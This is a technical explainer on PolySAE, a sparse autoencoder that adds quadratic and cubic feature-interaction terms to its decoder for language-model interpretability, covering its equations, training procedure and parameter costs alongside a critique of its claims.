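# Higher-order feature interactions in sparse autoencoders for language models

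## What does a sparse autoencoder do, and why might adding features not be enough?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each signal as a sum of a few learned components, or features, from a dictionary of many thousands. Many features have a plain description, such as "text in French" or "mentions a dog". In mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, researchers use SAEs to find which concepts a model represents and to steer the model by strengthening or weakening one of them.

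A standard SAE only adds its features together. Some newer designs also give pairs or triples of features their own contribution, based on the product of their activations. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a design for language models, motivated by the observation that meanings often don't simply add up. For example, "Starbucks" is a company, but adding the meaning of "star" to the meaning of "coffee" doesn't give the meaning of a company.

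### What an SAE takes apart

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called the activation vector. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still often study, this vector has 768 entries. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at one token. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) express the residual stream at a given layer as the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all earlier modules.

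The individual entries of an activation vector rarely have a clear meaning, and nothing in the residual stream makes one axis more natural than another. Interpretability researchers therefore look for meaningful directions in the space. Their working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a concept corresponds to a direction and that the activation's extent along it measures how strongly the concept is present. In the strong version, this is true of all concepts, so an activation is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions.

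A space of 768 dimensions has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs many more concepts than that. Superposition is the idea that networks represent the extra concepts by letting directions overlap. A reading along one direction then also picks up part of every overlapping feature that is active at the same time. This interference does little harm if few features are active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest example, with two features in a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a readout that sets negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly, whereas any linear readout misses at least half of the variance of each.

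Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks and left open which findings apply to real models. Barez and colleagues note that neurons can respond to several unrelated concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own, and that SAE-like methods can return interpretable features where no superposition exists. Interpretable features from an SAE are therefore weak evidence for superposition, the hypothesis that motivated SAEs.

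### From activation to features and back

An SAE takes an activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries and turns it into a code $z$ with $d_{sae}$ entries, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds the activation from the code. Koromilas and colleagues write the two steps as

$$z = \mathcal{S}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(E^{\top}x + b_{enc})\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + Dz$$

The first line is the encoder. The matrix $E$ contains one direction per feature, and $E^{\top}x$ measures how far the activation points along each direction. The bias $b_{enc}$ shifts these values, and the ReLU function sets negative values to zero. The sparsifier $\mathcal{S}$ then keeps a small number of the remaining values and sets the rest to zero. In the main PolySAE experiments, the dictionary has 16,384 features, up to 64 of which can be active on a token.

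The second line is the decoder. Each column of $D$ is the decoder direction $d_i$ of one feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activation and adds the results to a fixed vector $b_{dec}$, which gives $\hat{x} = b_{dec} + z_1d_1 + z_2d_2 + \dots$. Inactive features add nothing to this sum.

Training adjusts both halves of the SAE to reduce the reconstruction loss $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$, the squared distance between the original and rebuilt vectors, over hundreds of millions of tokens. No one specifies in advance which concepts the features should represent. A person or another language model names each feature afterwards by inspecting the texts on which it is most active.

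Without some pressure towards sparsity, there would be no reason to expect the features to be interpretable. Early SAEs added a term to the loss that penalizes the sum of the activations, but this also lowers the activations of features that are clearly present. The three sparsifiers relevant to PolySAE don't use this penalty.

TopK keeps the $K$ largest values on each token and sets the others to zero, so $K$ sets the number of active features directly, without tuning. Some features may never enter the top $K$ and so receive no training. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that an auxiliary loss removes almost all of these dead features by the end of training.

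BatchTopK applies the same budget to a batch of tokens. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) keep the $n \times K$ largest values among the batch's $n$ tokens, so $K$ becomes the average number of active features per token. Their SAE activated a single feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison across tokens, so that a token's features do not depend on the other tokens in its batch.

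Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) introduced Matryoshka training in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. It changes the loss but not the selection rule. It uses a series of nested dictionaries of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$ and adds up the reconstruction error for each. The first $m_1$ features have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then the first $m_2$, and so on to the full width. As a result, early features become general and later ones specialise. Strictly speaking, Matryoshka training is not a sparsifier, and Bussmann and colleagues combined it with BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. Koromilas and colleagues list it as a third sparsifier beside the other two, and this report does the same for convenience.

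### The argument from "Starbucks"

In the decoder equation, a feature with a given activation contributes the same amount to the reconstruction regardless of which other features are active. If the "coffee" feature has an activation of 3, it adds three times its decoder direction, whether it appears in a sentence about breakfast, in a report on commodity prices, or alongside an active "star" feature.

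Koromilas and colleagues argue that this leaves an SAE two unsatisfactory ways to represent "Starbucks". It can give the company its own feature, but that feature is a single dictionary entry that doesn't show its parts. Or it can add the "star" and "coffee" features, but the sum is then the same as for any token on which the two are active for unrelated reasons. A linear decoder therefore cannot distinguish co-occurrence, where two features are merely active on the same token, from composition, where they jointly represent something that their sum does not express. Koromilas and colleagues also give examples from word formation ("administrators", where a stem and an ending make a new word) and idiom ("kick the bucket").

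These examples show that the meaning of "Starbucks" goes beyond its parts, but they don't show how a language model's activations represent that meaning. A model's MLPs are nonlinear and write new directions into the residual stream. By the middle layers, where researchers usually train SAEs, an earlier MLP may already have added a "Starbucks" direction. A dedicated feature would then correctly describe the activation, and the composition would have happened in the earlier computation. The linguistic examples therefore don't add to the evidence that the strong linear hypothesis fails in places. Barez and colleagues list independent evidence for this, including nonlinear interactions between features and features that occupy curved surfaces or several subspaces.

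A product term cannot distinguish composition from co-occurrence when the codes are identical. Suppose "star" and "coffee" are as active on a token in a gossip column about a film star's coffee habit as they are on "Starbucks", and no other feature distinguishes the two tokens. Any decoder, linear or not, returns the same vector for both, because its only input is the code, and the product of the two activations is also the same. The outputs can differ only if the codes do, through a third feature or different activation strengths. A product term does give the pair its own direction, so the decoder can add something brand-like when both features are active while "star" keeps its ordinary direction in a text about astronomy.

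Koromilas and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing in which the "star" and "coffee" directions span a plane. Adding the two always gives a point in that plane, whereas their product moves the representation into a new dimension, labelled "Brand". The drawing is right for a dictionary of two features. But a real dictionary has 16,384 directions in a space of 768 dimensions, and unless training went badly wrong, weighted sums of them already reach every point in that space, including any "Brand" direction. The product can only move the representation outside the span of the features active at that moment, which covers at most 64 of the 768 dimensions. An ordinary SAE can also leave that span, but it has to activate a different feature to do so.

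A sufficiently wide SAE loses little accuracy by only adding features. Koromilas and colleagues accept that one large dictionary could hold morphemes, words, phrases and compounds as separate entries, and that it would reconstruct activations well and allow good interventions. They object that the entry for "Starbucks" would then have no stated connection to the entries for "star" and "coffee", so the dictionary wouldn't help anyone understand how the first arises from the other two. The objection is fair, but the connection may be recoverable. Bussmann and colleagues cite work with "meta-SAEs", which found that SAE features are often themselves composed of more basic ones.

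Reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence in this dispute. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders Through the Representation of Polysemous Words*. They tested SAEs on words with several meanings and found that designs with a better trade-off between error and sparsity do not necessarily extract better single-meaning features.

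### Why sparsity produces compounds anyway

A "Starbucks" feature in a trained dictionary may suggest, but does not prove, that the model's vector for the company is more than a sum of simpler features, because the pressure towards sparsity creates compound features even where a sum would be adequate. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of colours and shapes. Two features, "red" and "triangle", fully describe a red triangle, but an SAE with room for a "red triangle" feature can describe it with one, and the training objective rewards using fewer active features.

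Two better-known distortions have the same origin. One is feature splitting, in which a concept that has one feature in a small SAE has several in a larger one. For example, a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as plain characters) splits into separate features for digits, letters and encoded text. Splitting can be harmless or even useful, but the larger dictionary may no longer have a feature for the general concept, whose direction then remains only as a component of each more specific feature.

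In feature absorption, the general feature remains but fails to activate on some tokens it should cover. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B that picks out tokens beginning with S, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 81%. It does not activate on the token "short". A feature for the word "short" activates instead, and its decoder direction includes part of the "starts with S" direction. After the researchers removed that part, switching off the "short" feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer about the first letter. They found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they examined. They also produced it in a toy experiment with four artificial features. The SAE recovered the features when they occurred independently of one another, but absorption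 appeared when one of them occurred only together with another.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived both effects from the mathematics of the objective. He showed that in an optimal dictionary, no feature is active only when some other feature is active. "Labrador" and "dog" violate this condition, since every labrador is a dog. Splitting "dog" into breeds removes the violation, and so does absorption, where "dog" does not activate on labradors. He checked 14 million pairs of features in a GPT-2 Small SAE and found no violations on text similar to its training data, but he did find violations on French, German and program code. He also studied the limit of very wide dictionaries, where one feature per data point is among the best solutions. His proofs concern SAEs with a penalty on the activations, so they do not automatically apply to TopK SAEs, though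 the incentive to describe a token with fewer features is the same.

Matryoshka training reduces absorption because the early features must work without the later ones. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that it doesn't guarantee the same features from one training run to the next. This instability affects SAEs in general. Barez and colleagues report that SAEs with different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features, which makes it hard to claim that a compound has one definite set of parts.

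A single dedicated feature can represent the token "Starbucks". A linear decoder that keeps the parts visible needs three active features: "star", "coffee" and one to correct their sum. With a product term, the first two are enough. Product terms therefore reduce the number of active features needed to describe the token in parts, but a dedicated feature still needs the fewest, and nothing in the reconstruction loss favours splitting the company's name into parts. The argument for product terms is that the dictionary has limited width. Its 16,384 features form about 134 million pairs, and even if only a small fraction of these are meaningful together, they cannot all have their own entry. Whether an SAE with product terms actually forms "Starbucks" from its parts is an empirical question that linguistic arguments cannot settle.

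### Binding by multiplication, and its size

The idea that multiplication can join concepts is much older than SAEs. Koromilas and colleagues trace it to a dispute in cognitive science over whether neural networks can represent structured thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, because both thoughts arrange the same parts differently. They doubted that networks of simple connected units had anything corresponding to parts and arrangements.

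Smolensky (1990) replied with tensor product binding, which combines two vectors by multiplying every entry of the first by every entry of the second and keeping the whole table of products. One vector stands for a role, such as the subject of a sentence, and the other for whatever fills it. The sum of the tables for several roles represents the sentence, and each constituent can be recovered from that sum if the role vectors are sufficiently distinct. The combination has its own representation and the parts stay intact, which is what Koromilas and colleagues want for "administrators" and its stem and suffix.

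An SAE with product terms multiplies feature activations together but does not assign roles to the features. Because "star" times "coffee" equals "coffee" times "star", the products record which features were active together and how strongly, but not which one modifies the other. This hardly matters for "Starbucks", but it means the products can't distinguish "John loves the girl" from "the girl loves John" unless the encoder already has separate features for John as lover and John as beloved.

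The more immediate obstacle is size. The code in the PolySAE experiments has 16,384 entries, so the table of their pairwise products has about 268 million. In GPT-2 Small, each product would need a direction of 768 numbers, for a total of about 206 billion parameters, compared with about 25 million for the entire ordinary SAE. Counting "star–coffee" and "coffee–star" as one pair would only halve the total. A full table of triples would need more than three quadrillion parameters.

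Even with unlimited memory, there would be too little text to learn each combination of features separately. Koromilas and colleagues trained their GPT-2 Small SAEs on 300 million tokens. If all features were active equally often and independently, with 64 on every token, a given pair would occur together around 4,500 times in that corpus and a given triple around 17 times. Seventeen examples are far too few to determine the 768 numbers that make up a triple's direction. Real features differ enormously in frequency, so many pairs, and even more triples, would never occur in the corpus. A usable decoder therefore has to let many pairs and triples share the same small set of directions.

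## How can a decoder represent pairs and triples of features?

PolySAE avoids the size problem by not storing a direction for each pair. Its decoder condenses the code into a few dozen weighted sums, then squares and cubes them. Multiplying out a squared sum gives a product for every pair of features in it, and cubing does the same for triples, so the reconstruction includes pairs and triples without separate parameters for each. Squaring also produces terms that involve only one feature, and it makes all pairs share one small set of directions.

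### The full decoder and the compact one

With unlimited memory and text, the decoder that Koromilas and colleagues have in mind would be

$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + Az + \lambda_2\,B(z\otimes z) + \lambda_3\,\Gamma(z\otimes z\otimes z)$$

The first two terms are the ordinary SAE decoder, with $A$ in place of $D$. The expression $z\otimes z$ is the list of every activation multiplied by every activation. For a code with three features, $z = (2, 3, 0)$, it is $(4, 6, 0, 6, 9, 0, 0, 0, 0)$. The list of triple products, $z\otimes z\otimes z$, has 27 entries. The matrix $B$ has one column for each entry of the pair list, and $\Gamma$ has one for each entry of the triple list. Each column is a direction in the model's activation space. $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ scale the quadratic and cubic parts, and training adjusts them along with the other parameters. Setting both to zero gives an ordinary SAE.

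The compact form replaces the three large matrices with one shared matrix $U$ and three smaller ones. $U$ has a row for each feature and $R_1$ columns. The decoder uses it to compute a list of weighted sums, or projections, of the code:

$$p = U^{\top}z, \qquad p_r = \sum_i U_{ir}\,z_i$$

It then builds the reconstruction from these projections:

$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + C_1\,p + \lambda_2\,C_2\,(p_{1:R_2})^2 + \lambda_3\,C_3\,(p_{1:R_3})^3$$

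The powers apply to each entry separately. Only the first $R_2$ projections enter the quadratic term, and only the first $R_3$ enter the cubic term. $R_2$ and $R_3$ are the interaction ranks. For GPT-2 Small, $R_1$ is 768, the size of the activation vector, and both interaction ranks are 64. For Gemma-2-2B and two models from Pythia, a family of open research models, $R_1$ also equals the size of the activation vector, and both interaction ranks are 128.

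To see that the two forms agree, multiply out one squared projection:

$$p_r^2 = \sum_i\sum_j U_{ir}U_{jr}\,z_iz_j$$

The matrix $C_2$ has a column $c_r$ for each squared projection, and the decoder adds up the terms $p_r^2\,c_r$. Collecting everything in this sum that multiplies $z_iz_j$ gives

$$B_{(i,j)} = \sum_{r=1}^{R_2} U_{ir}U_{jr}\,c_r$$

This is column $(i,j)$ of the pair dictionary $B$, the direction that the decoder adds, before scaling by $\lambda_2$, for each unit of the product $z_iz_j$. A pair gets a strong direction if both features have large weights in the same column of $U$. It gets no direction if at least one of the two features has weight zero in every column of $U$. Columns $(i,j)$ and $(j,i)$ of $B$ are equal and both appear in the sum, so two different features together contribute $2\lambda_2 z_iz_jB_{(i,j)}$.

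The cubic term works the same way but multiplies three entries of $U$, and each set of three different features appears six times. In the linear term, the decoder direction of feature $i$ is $C_1$ times row $i$ of $U$. This form does not restrict the linear term, because with $R_1 = 768$ it can express any linear dictionary for GPT-2 Small.

### A worked example with one interaction direction

Suppose a dictionary has three features, "star", "coffee" and "oil", and the decoder has a single column $U = (1/\sqrt2,\ 1/\sqrt2,\ 0)$. On some token, their activations are 2, 3 and 0. The projection is $p = 5/\sqrt2$, about 3.54, and its square is 12.5. The full form gives the same result. The product of $U$'s entries is ½ for every pairing of "star" and "coffee", including each with itself, and zero for any pairing that includes "oil", so the sum is ½ × (4 + 6 + 6 + 9) = 12.5.

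Only 6 of the 12.5 comes from "star" and "coffee" together. The other 6.5 comes from self-terms, which each depend on one feature alone: ½ × 2² = 2 for "star" and ½ × 3² = 4.5 for "coffee". A large quadratic term therefore doesn't mean that two features interacted, since "star" alone with an activation of 5 would also give 12.5.

The cube of the projection is about 44.2, and none of it comes from three different features, because only two are active.

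| Part of the power | Squared projection | Cubed projection |
|---|---|---|
| One feature alone | 6.5 | 12.4 |
| Two different features | 6.0 | 31.8 |
| Three different features | none possible | 0 |
| Total | 12.5 | 44.2 |

Most of the cubic term here comes from products such as "star" squared times "coffee". So the quadratic term includes single features as well as pairs, and the cubic term includes single features and pairs as well as triples.

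The self-terms' share of the square in a real decoder depends on the signs of the weights. With TopK, up to 64 features feed each projection. If all 64 contributed equally and with the same sign, self-terms would make up only 1/64 of the square. If the signs were random, the cross terms would cancel on average, leaving only self-terms in the average square. Trained decoders could lie anywhere between these cases.

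The decoder first adds up the activations, then multiplies the total by itself. The products of different features are one part of the result. Koromilas and colleagues describe a different order in their summary for lay readers, where concepts "multiply and bind together".

### Factorisation machines and polynomial networks

Models of this kind are older than SAEs, and one family, factorisation machines, leaves out the self-terms. *Factorization Machines* (Rendle, 2010) addresses very sparse data, such as recommender system records, where most users have rated very few items. Most pairs of user and item never occur, so a separate weight for each pair would be impossible to estimate. A factorisation machine gives each feature a short vector and uses the dot product of two vectors as the weight of the pair. A user and a film that have never occurred together still get a weight, because the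 model has learned both vectors from other pairs. According to *Convex Factorization Machines*, this reduces the number of parameters needed for the pair weights from $d^2$ to $kd$, for $d$ input features and vectors of length $k$.

This sharing is what PolySAE needs for rare pairs and triples, and Koromilas and colleagues cite factorisation machines as a precedent for it. A factorisation machine, however, sums only over pairs of different features. Dive into Deep Learning's *Factorization Machines* describes the rearrangement that makes the sum cheap. In the notation of the example, it is

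$$\sum_{i<j}U_iU_j\,z_iz_j = \tfrac12\Big[\Big(\sum_i U_iz_i\Big)^2-\sum_i U_i^2z_i^2\Big]$$

The right-hand side squares the projection, subtracts the self-terms and halves the rest. For "star" and "coffee" this gives ½ × (12.5 − 6.5) = 3, which comes only from their product. If either feature is inactive, the result is zero.

Polynomial networks keep the self-terms. *Multi-output Polynomial Networks and Factorization Machines* (2017) describes them as neural networks whose activation function squares the input to each hidden unit. PolySAE's quadratic term fits this description, with 64 hidden units and 768 outputs for GPT-2 Small. *Polynomial Networks and Factorization Machines* (2016) explains how polynomial networks differ from factorisation machines in terms of kernels, which are functions that score an input against a vector of weights. Polynomial networks use a power of a weighted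 sum, which includes all combinations of features, with repeats, while factorisation machines use the ANOVA kernel, which includes only combinations of distinct features.

The ANOVA kernel also exists for triples. If $s_2$ is the sum of the squares of the contributions $U_iz_i$ and $s_3$ is the sum of their cubes, then the part of $p^3$ that comes from three different features, counted once per triple, is $(p^3 - 3ps_2 + 2s_3)/6$. In the example this is zero because only two features are active. A version of PolySAE without self-terms would therefore need only two extra sums for each interaction direction.

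One reason to keep the self-terms is that they let a feature's contribution change direction as its activation grows, which a linear decoder can't do. Strong and weak instances of a concept may well differ in this way. But self-terms involve only single features, so if they account for part or all of PolySAE's gain over an ordinary SAE, that gain would be weak evidence about composition. Testing a decoder with self-terms but no cross terms would show how much they contribute.

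### How context changes what a feature adds

Koromilas and colleagues point out that in PolySAE, unlike in an ordinary SAE, a feature's contribution depends on which other features are active. In the example, switching on "star" at an activation of 2 while "coffee" is off raises the squared projection from 0 to 2. With "coffee" already at 3, the same change raises it from 4.5 to 12.5, an increase of 8.

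More generally, let $q_r$ be the part of projection $r$ that comes from all the other active features, and let $a = U_{ir}z_i$ be the part from feature $i$. Switching on feature $i$ adds $2q_ra + a^2$ to the square and $3q_r^2a + 3q_ra^2 + a^3$ to the cube. In both expressions, the last term is the self-term and the rest is the effect of context. The other features matter only through the sums $q_r$, so one strongly active feature has the same effect as ten weak ones that produce the same sums. GPT-2 Small's decoder has 64 of these sums.

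The equations also imply a stricter limit. Since $R_1$ equals the size of the activation vector in all four models, the matrix $C_1$ in the linear term $C_1p$ is square. Unless training went badly wrong, $C_1$ is also invertible, so the linear term determines $p$. The quadratic and cubic terms depend only on $p$, so the linear term determines them too. Two codes with the same linear term therefore get the same reconstruction, whichever features they contain.

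PolySAE's decoder is thus an ordinary linear decoder followed by a fixed nonlinear map. For GPT-2 Small, this map turns 64 straight directions into curves and leaves the other 704 straight. As $p_r$ changes, the reconstruction moves along $p_r$ times a column of $C_1$, plus $\lambda_2p_r^2$ times a column of $C_2$, plus $\lambda_3p_r^3$ times a column of $C_3$. Unlike PolySAE, a full pair dictionary could assign different product terms to two sets of features that have the same sum.

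The product terms can still be useful. Different sparse codes will rarely have exactly the same sum, so the decoder can treat the region around "star" plus "coffee" differently from other regions. But it will apply nearly the same correction to any other features whose directions add up to a nearby point. The decoder learns a correction for a region of activation space, and interpreting that correction as an interaction between two named features requires separate evidence.

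### The reasons behind the design

Koromilas and colleagues base PolySAE on four principles: a linear encoder, polynomial reconstruction, a shared low-rank projection, and constraints on the ranks and on $U$.

The encoder is linear to keep the features interpretable. It is the same as in any other SAE, so researchers can still visualise, cluster and intervene on features in the usual ways. Koromilas and colleagues support this choice with the linear representation hypothesis and the success of linear probes, which are classifiers that detect a concept from a weighted sum of activations.

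A linear encoder also limits which compositions PolySAE can find. PolySAE can represent "Starbucks" as "star" times "coffee" only if the model's activation on that token points partly along the encoder directions of both features. Training may produce this alignment, since the gradient from the product terms also reaches the encoder, but it isn't guaranteed. The encoder also has to find the code in a single pass, although the best code for a curved decoder depends on how the features combine. Single-pass encoders have known limits even when the decoder is linear. *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* (Sun, 2026) proposes a compromise between a single pass and a separate optimisation for each input, based on grouping related features.

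Polynomial reconstruction has precedents in several fields. Volterra series describe a nonlinear system as a sum of terms of increasing order, and some computer-vision methods summarise an image through products of its features. These precedents make polynomials a reasonable way to represent interactions, but they are not evidence that language models combine concepts by multiplying two or three activations.

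The shared projection keeps the decoder small. It also makes all three orders use the same weighted sums of features, which Koromilas and colleagues expect to make the interactions coherent. In the original extension of factorisation machines to higher orders, which *Higher-Order Factorization Machines* (2016) sets out, each order instead has its own matrix of feature weights.

Sharing ties a feature's interactions to its linear direction, since both come from the same row of $U$. Unless $C_1$ shrinks some directions almost to nothing, two features with nearly the same decoder direction must have nearly the same row, so they interact with everything else in nearly the same way. For example, if "coffee" and "cocoa" have similar directions, "star" with "cocoa" gets almost the same correction as "star" with "coffee", even though only "star" with "coffee" suggests a company.

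The ranks must satisfy $R_1 \ge R_2 \ge R_3$, following the idea from approximation theory that lower-order terms should have more capacity than higher-order ones. The quadratic term uses a subset of the linear term's projections, and the cubic term uses a subset of the quadratic term's. In the trained models, $R_2$ and $R_3$ are equal, so only the linear term has a higher rank than the others.

Finally, the columns of $U$ must be orthonormal, meaning that they are perpendicular to each other and have length one. This prevents columns from duplicating each other and fixes their scale. Without a fixed scale, one could double a column of $U$ and divide the matching columns of $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ by 2, 4 and 8 without changing the decoder.

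Orthonormality does not entirely remove rotational ambiguity, although Koromilas and colleagues also credit it with doing so. Rotating the 704 columns of $U$ that enter only the linear term, and rotating $C_1$ to match, changes neither the output nor the orthonormality. The 64 interaction columns are different because the decoder squares each projection separately. Rotating the projections (3, 4) to (5, 0) changes their squares from (9, 16) to (25, 0), and $C_2$ can't in general make up for this. An individual interaction column may therefore be worth inspecting for meaning, whereas any one of the other 704 is arbitrary.

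### How training works

At the start of training, $U$ is a random matrix with orthonormal columns, $\lambda_2$ is −0.5 and $\lambda_3$ is 0.5. The decoder is therefore nonlinear from the first step, rather than starting as a trained linear SAE. The non-zero values matter because $C_2$ would receive no gradient if $\lambda_2$ were zero. The signs matter much less, since $C_2$ can absorb them. The final values of $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ don't measure how much the interactions contribute, because halving $\lambda_2$ and doubling $C_2$ gives the same decoder.

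Each training step uses a batch of 4,096 tokens. In the version with TopK, it runs as follows:

1. The encoder computes a value for each feature from the activation vector, as in an ordinary SAE.
2. The algorithm feeds the decoder a code in which a single feature has an activation of one, measures the length of the output, and multiplies that feature's encoder value by this length. It does the same for every feature.
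3. ReLU and TopK select up to 64 active features from the rescaled values.
4. The decoder computes the projections $p$, squares and cubes the first 64 of them for GPT-2 Small, and adds up the linear, quadratic and cubic terms.
5. The algorithm computes the usual reconstruction loss, plus any terms that a particular design such as Matryoshka requires. A gradient step then changes all the parameters.
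6. A correction called QR retraction makes the columns of $U$ orthonormal again.

The rescaling in step 2 ranks features by roughly how much they would add to the output. In a linear decoder, the ranking would be exact for features taken one at a time, because each feature's output grows in proportion to its activation. This isn't true in PolySAE because of its self-terms. When a feature's activation rises from 1 to 3, the linear part of its output triples, but the squared part becomes 9 times as large and the cubed part 27 times. The length of the output at an activation of 1 can therefore be a poor estimate of how much a strongly active feature adds.

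The same growth makes cubic models harder to train. Dive into Deep Learning warns that higher-order factorisation machines may be numerically unstable. Koromilas and colleagues clip the gradient to a maximum norm of 1 and use a constant learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴.

QR retraction is necessary because an ordinary gradient step does not keep the columns of $U$ exactly perpendicular and of length one. The QR decomposition writes $U$ as a matrix $Q$ with orthonormal columns times an upper-triangular matrix, and the algorithm then replaces $U$ with $Q$. The decomposition can be understood as a procedure that works through the columns in order. It scales the first column to length one, subtracts from the second its component along the first and scales the remainder to length one, then treats each later column the same way against all the columns before it.

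This procedure suits the nested ranks because the first 64 columns of $Q$ depend only on the first 64 columns of $U$ and span the same subspace. The 704 columns used only in the linear term therefore do not affect the interaction subspace during retraction.

A QR decomposition does not determine the sign of each column, so Koromilas and colleagues add a rule that fixes it. Without the rule, a column could flip sign between training steps. If it did, the projection of 3.54 in the example would become −3.54. Its square would stay at 12.5, but the linear and cubic terms would change sign and the reconstruction would jump. Training GPT-2 Small's PolySAE on 300 million tokens takes about 73,000 steps.

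### How many compounds can share 64 directions?

Koromilas and colleagues claim that PolySAE supports many more distinct compositions than a standard SAE with the same number of features. Their count is the number of pairs times $R_2$ plus the number of triples times $R_3$. For GPT-2 Small, with 134 million pairs and 733 billion triples, this is about 47 trillion.

This number counts weights, one for each pair or triple in each interaction direction. The weights can't vary independently, because every pair weight is a product of two entries of $U$ and every triple weight is a product of three. The first 64 columns of $U$, with about a million entries, determine all 47 trillion weights. To change how "star" interacts with "coffee", training has to change the row for one of them. Changing the row for "star" generally alters that feature's linear direction and its interactions with all 16,383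 other features.

The outputs are even more limited. Every column of the pair dictionary is a weighted sum of the 64 columns of $C_2$, so at most 64 pairs can have linearly independent directions, and any further pair's direction is a mixture of those. There are 134 million pairs, or about two million for each independent direction, so most compounds cannot have an independent direction of their own, whatever the values of $\lambda_2$ and the matrices.

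Sharing directions can work when few features are active at once, which is how an ordinary SAE fits 16,384 features into 768 dimensions. Sparsity helps the pair terms much less. If 64 features are active on a token, they form 2,016 pairs and 64 squares, all of which share the same 64 dimensions. They also form 41,664 triples, which have at most 64 dimensions of their own. Interference stays low only if nearly all of the weights on these terms are close to zero. A sparse $U$ would achieve that, but the loss has no term that favours one, and the random starting matrix spreads each column over all 16,384 features.

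Koromilas and colleagues regard this sharing as a strength. They describe the 64 directions as reusable modes of interaction, with many combinations using the same few modes. They also expect the low rank to favour coherent patterns over arbitrary ones and to reduce the risk of overfitting.

Regular word formation fits this account well. "Administrators" and "photographers" both join a stem to an ending that means a person who does something. Both words and hundreds of others could share one mode for "person who does this", and the stem's linear direction would supply the rest of the meaning. Such a mode could also represent a combination that never occurred in training, which is the main attraction of factorisation machines.

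The account fits irregular compounds badly, including the examples that motivated the method. "Kick the bucket" means to die, and no general rule derives that from kicking and buckets. For "Starbucks", a shared mode could supply "this is a brand name", but it couldn't easily supply which brand, since that information is useful for hardly any other pair. The linear terms would have to supply the company's identity, perhaps through a dedicated feature of the kind that PolySAE was meant to make unnecessary.

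Koromilas and colleagues also say that the low rank reflects a low-dimensional structure in how features interact, citing a test on GPT-2 Small in which interaction ranks above 64 did not improve reconstruction. The test only weakly supports this claim. An ordinary SAE without product terms reconstructs the activations about as well, so higher ranks might fail to help because interactions contribute little to reconstruction.

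## What do the interaction terms cost?

For GPT-2 Small, PolySAE has 2.7% more parameters than an ordinary SAE with the same number of features, and it takes 20% longer to train. The parameter overhead rises to almost 8% for Gemma-2-2B, mainly because of a matrix that belongs to the linear term. The interactions add very few parameters. The increase in training time is larger than the increase in parameters, and it may not shrink as dictionaries get wider.

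### Counting the parameters

At four bytes per number, the full table of pairs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with its 2 × 10¹¹ parameters, would fill about 825 gigabytes. The table of triples, with 3 × 10¹⁵ parameters, would fill about 13.5 petabytes. Google DeepMind (2025) trained over a trillion parameters in total for Gemma Scope 2, a collection of interpretability tools covering every size of its Gemma 3 models. The pair table for a single layer of GPT-2 Small would have about a fifth as many parameters.

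The factorised decoder avoids these tables. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists four standard SAE components: an encoder matrix, a decoder matrix $D$ and two biases. PolySAE keeps the encoder matrix and both biases, and replaces $D$ with a matrix $U$, which is the same size because $R_1 = d$.

| Part | Formula | Parameters for GPT-2 Small | Which design has it |
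|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder matrix and bias | $d\,d_{sae} + d_{sae}$ | 12,599,296 | both |
| Decoder bias | $d$ | 768 | both |
| Matrix with one row or column per feature ($D$ or $U$) | $d\,d_{sae}$ | 12,582,912 | both |
| $C_1$, linear term | $d^2$ | 589,824 | PolySAE |
| $C_2$ and $C_3$, interaction terms | $d(R_2+R_3)$ | 98,304 | PolySAE |
| $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ | 2 | 2 | PolySAE |

An ordinary SAE therefore has $2d\,d_{sae} + d + d_{sae}$ parameters, which is 25,182,976 for GPT-2 Small. PolySAE adds

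$$\Delta P = d^2 + d(R_2+R_3) + 2$$

This is 688,130 parameters, or 2.7%. Koromilas and colleagues give the same formula and round the result to 3%.

Only 98,304 of the extra parameters, about one in seven, are in the matrices that turn squares and cubes into directions. Nearly all the others are in $C_1$, which an ordinary SAE doesn't need. PolySAE needs it because the columns of $U$ must be orthonormal, and a good linear dictionary generally doesn't have that property. $C_1$ frees the linear term from this constraint.

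A different arrangement would avoid most of this overhead. The linear term determines the projections whenever $C_1$ is invertible, so a decoder could keep an ordinary matrix $D$, compute the linear term, and obtain the 64 interaction projections from it with a 64 × 768 matrix. This arrangement could express the same decoders with 147,458 extra parameters, or 0.6%, including $C_2$, $C_3$ and the two scale factors. The rest of the 2.7% comes from the way PolySAE enforces orthonormality.

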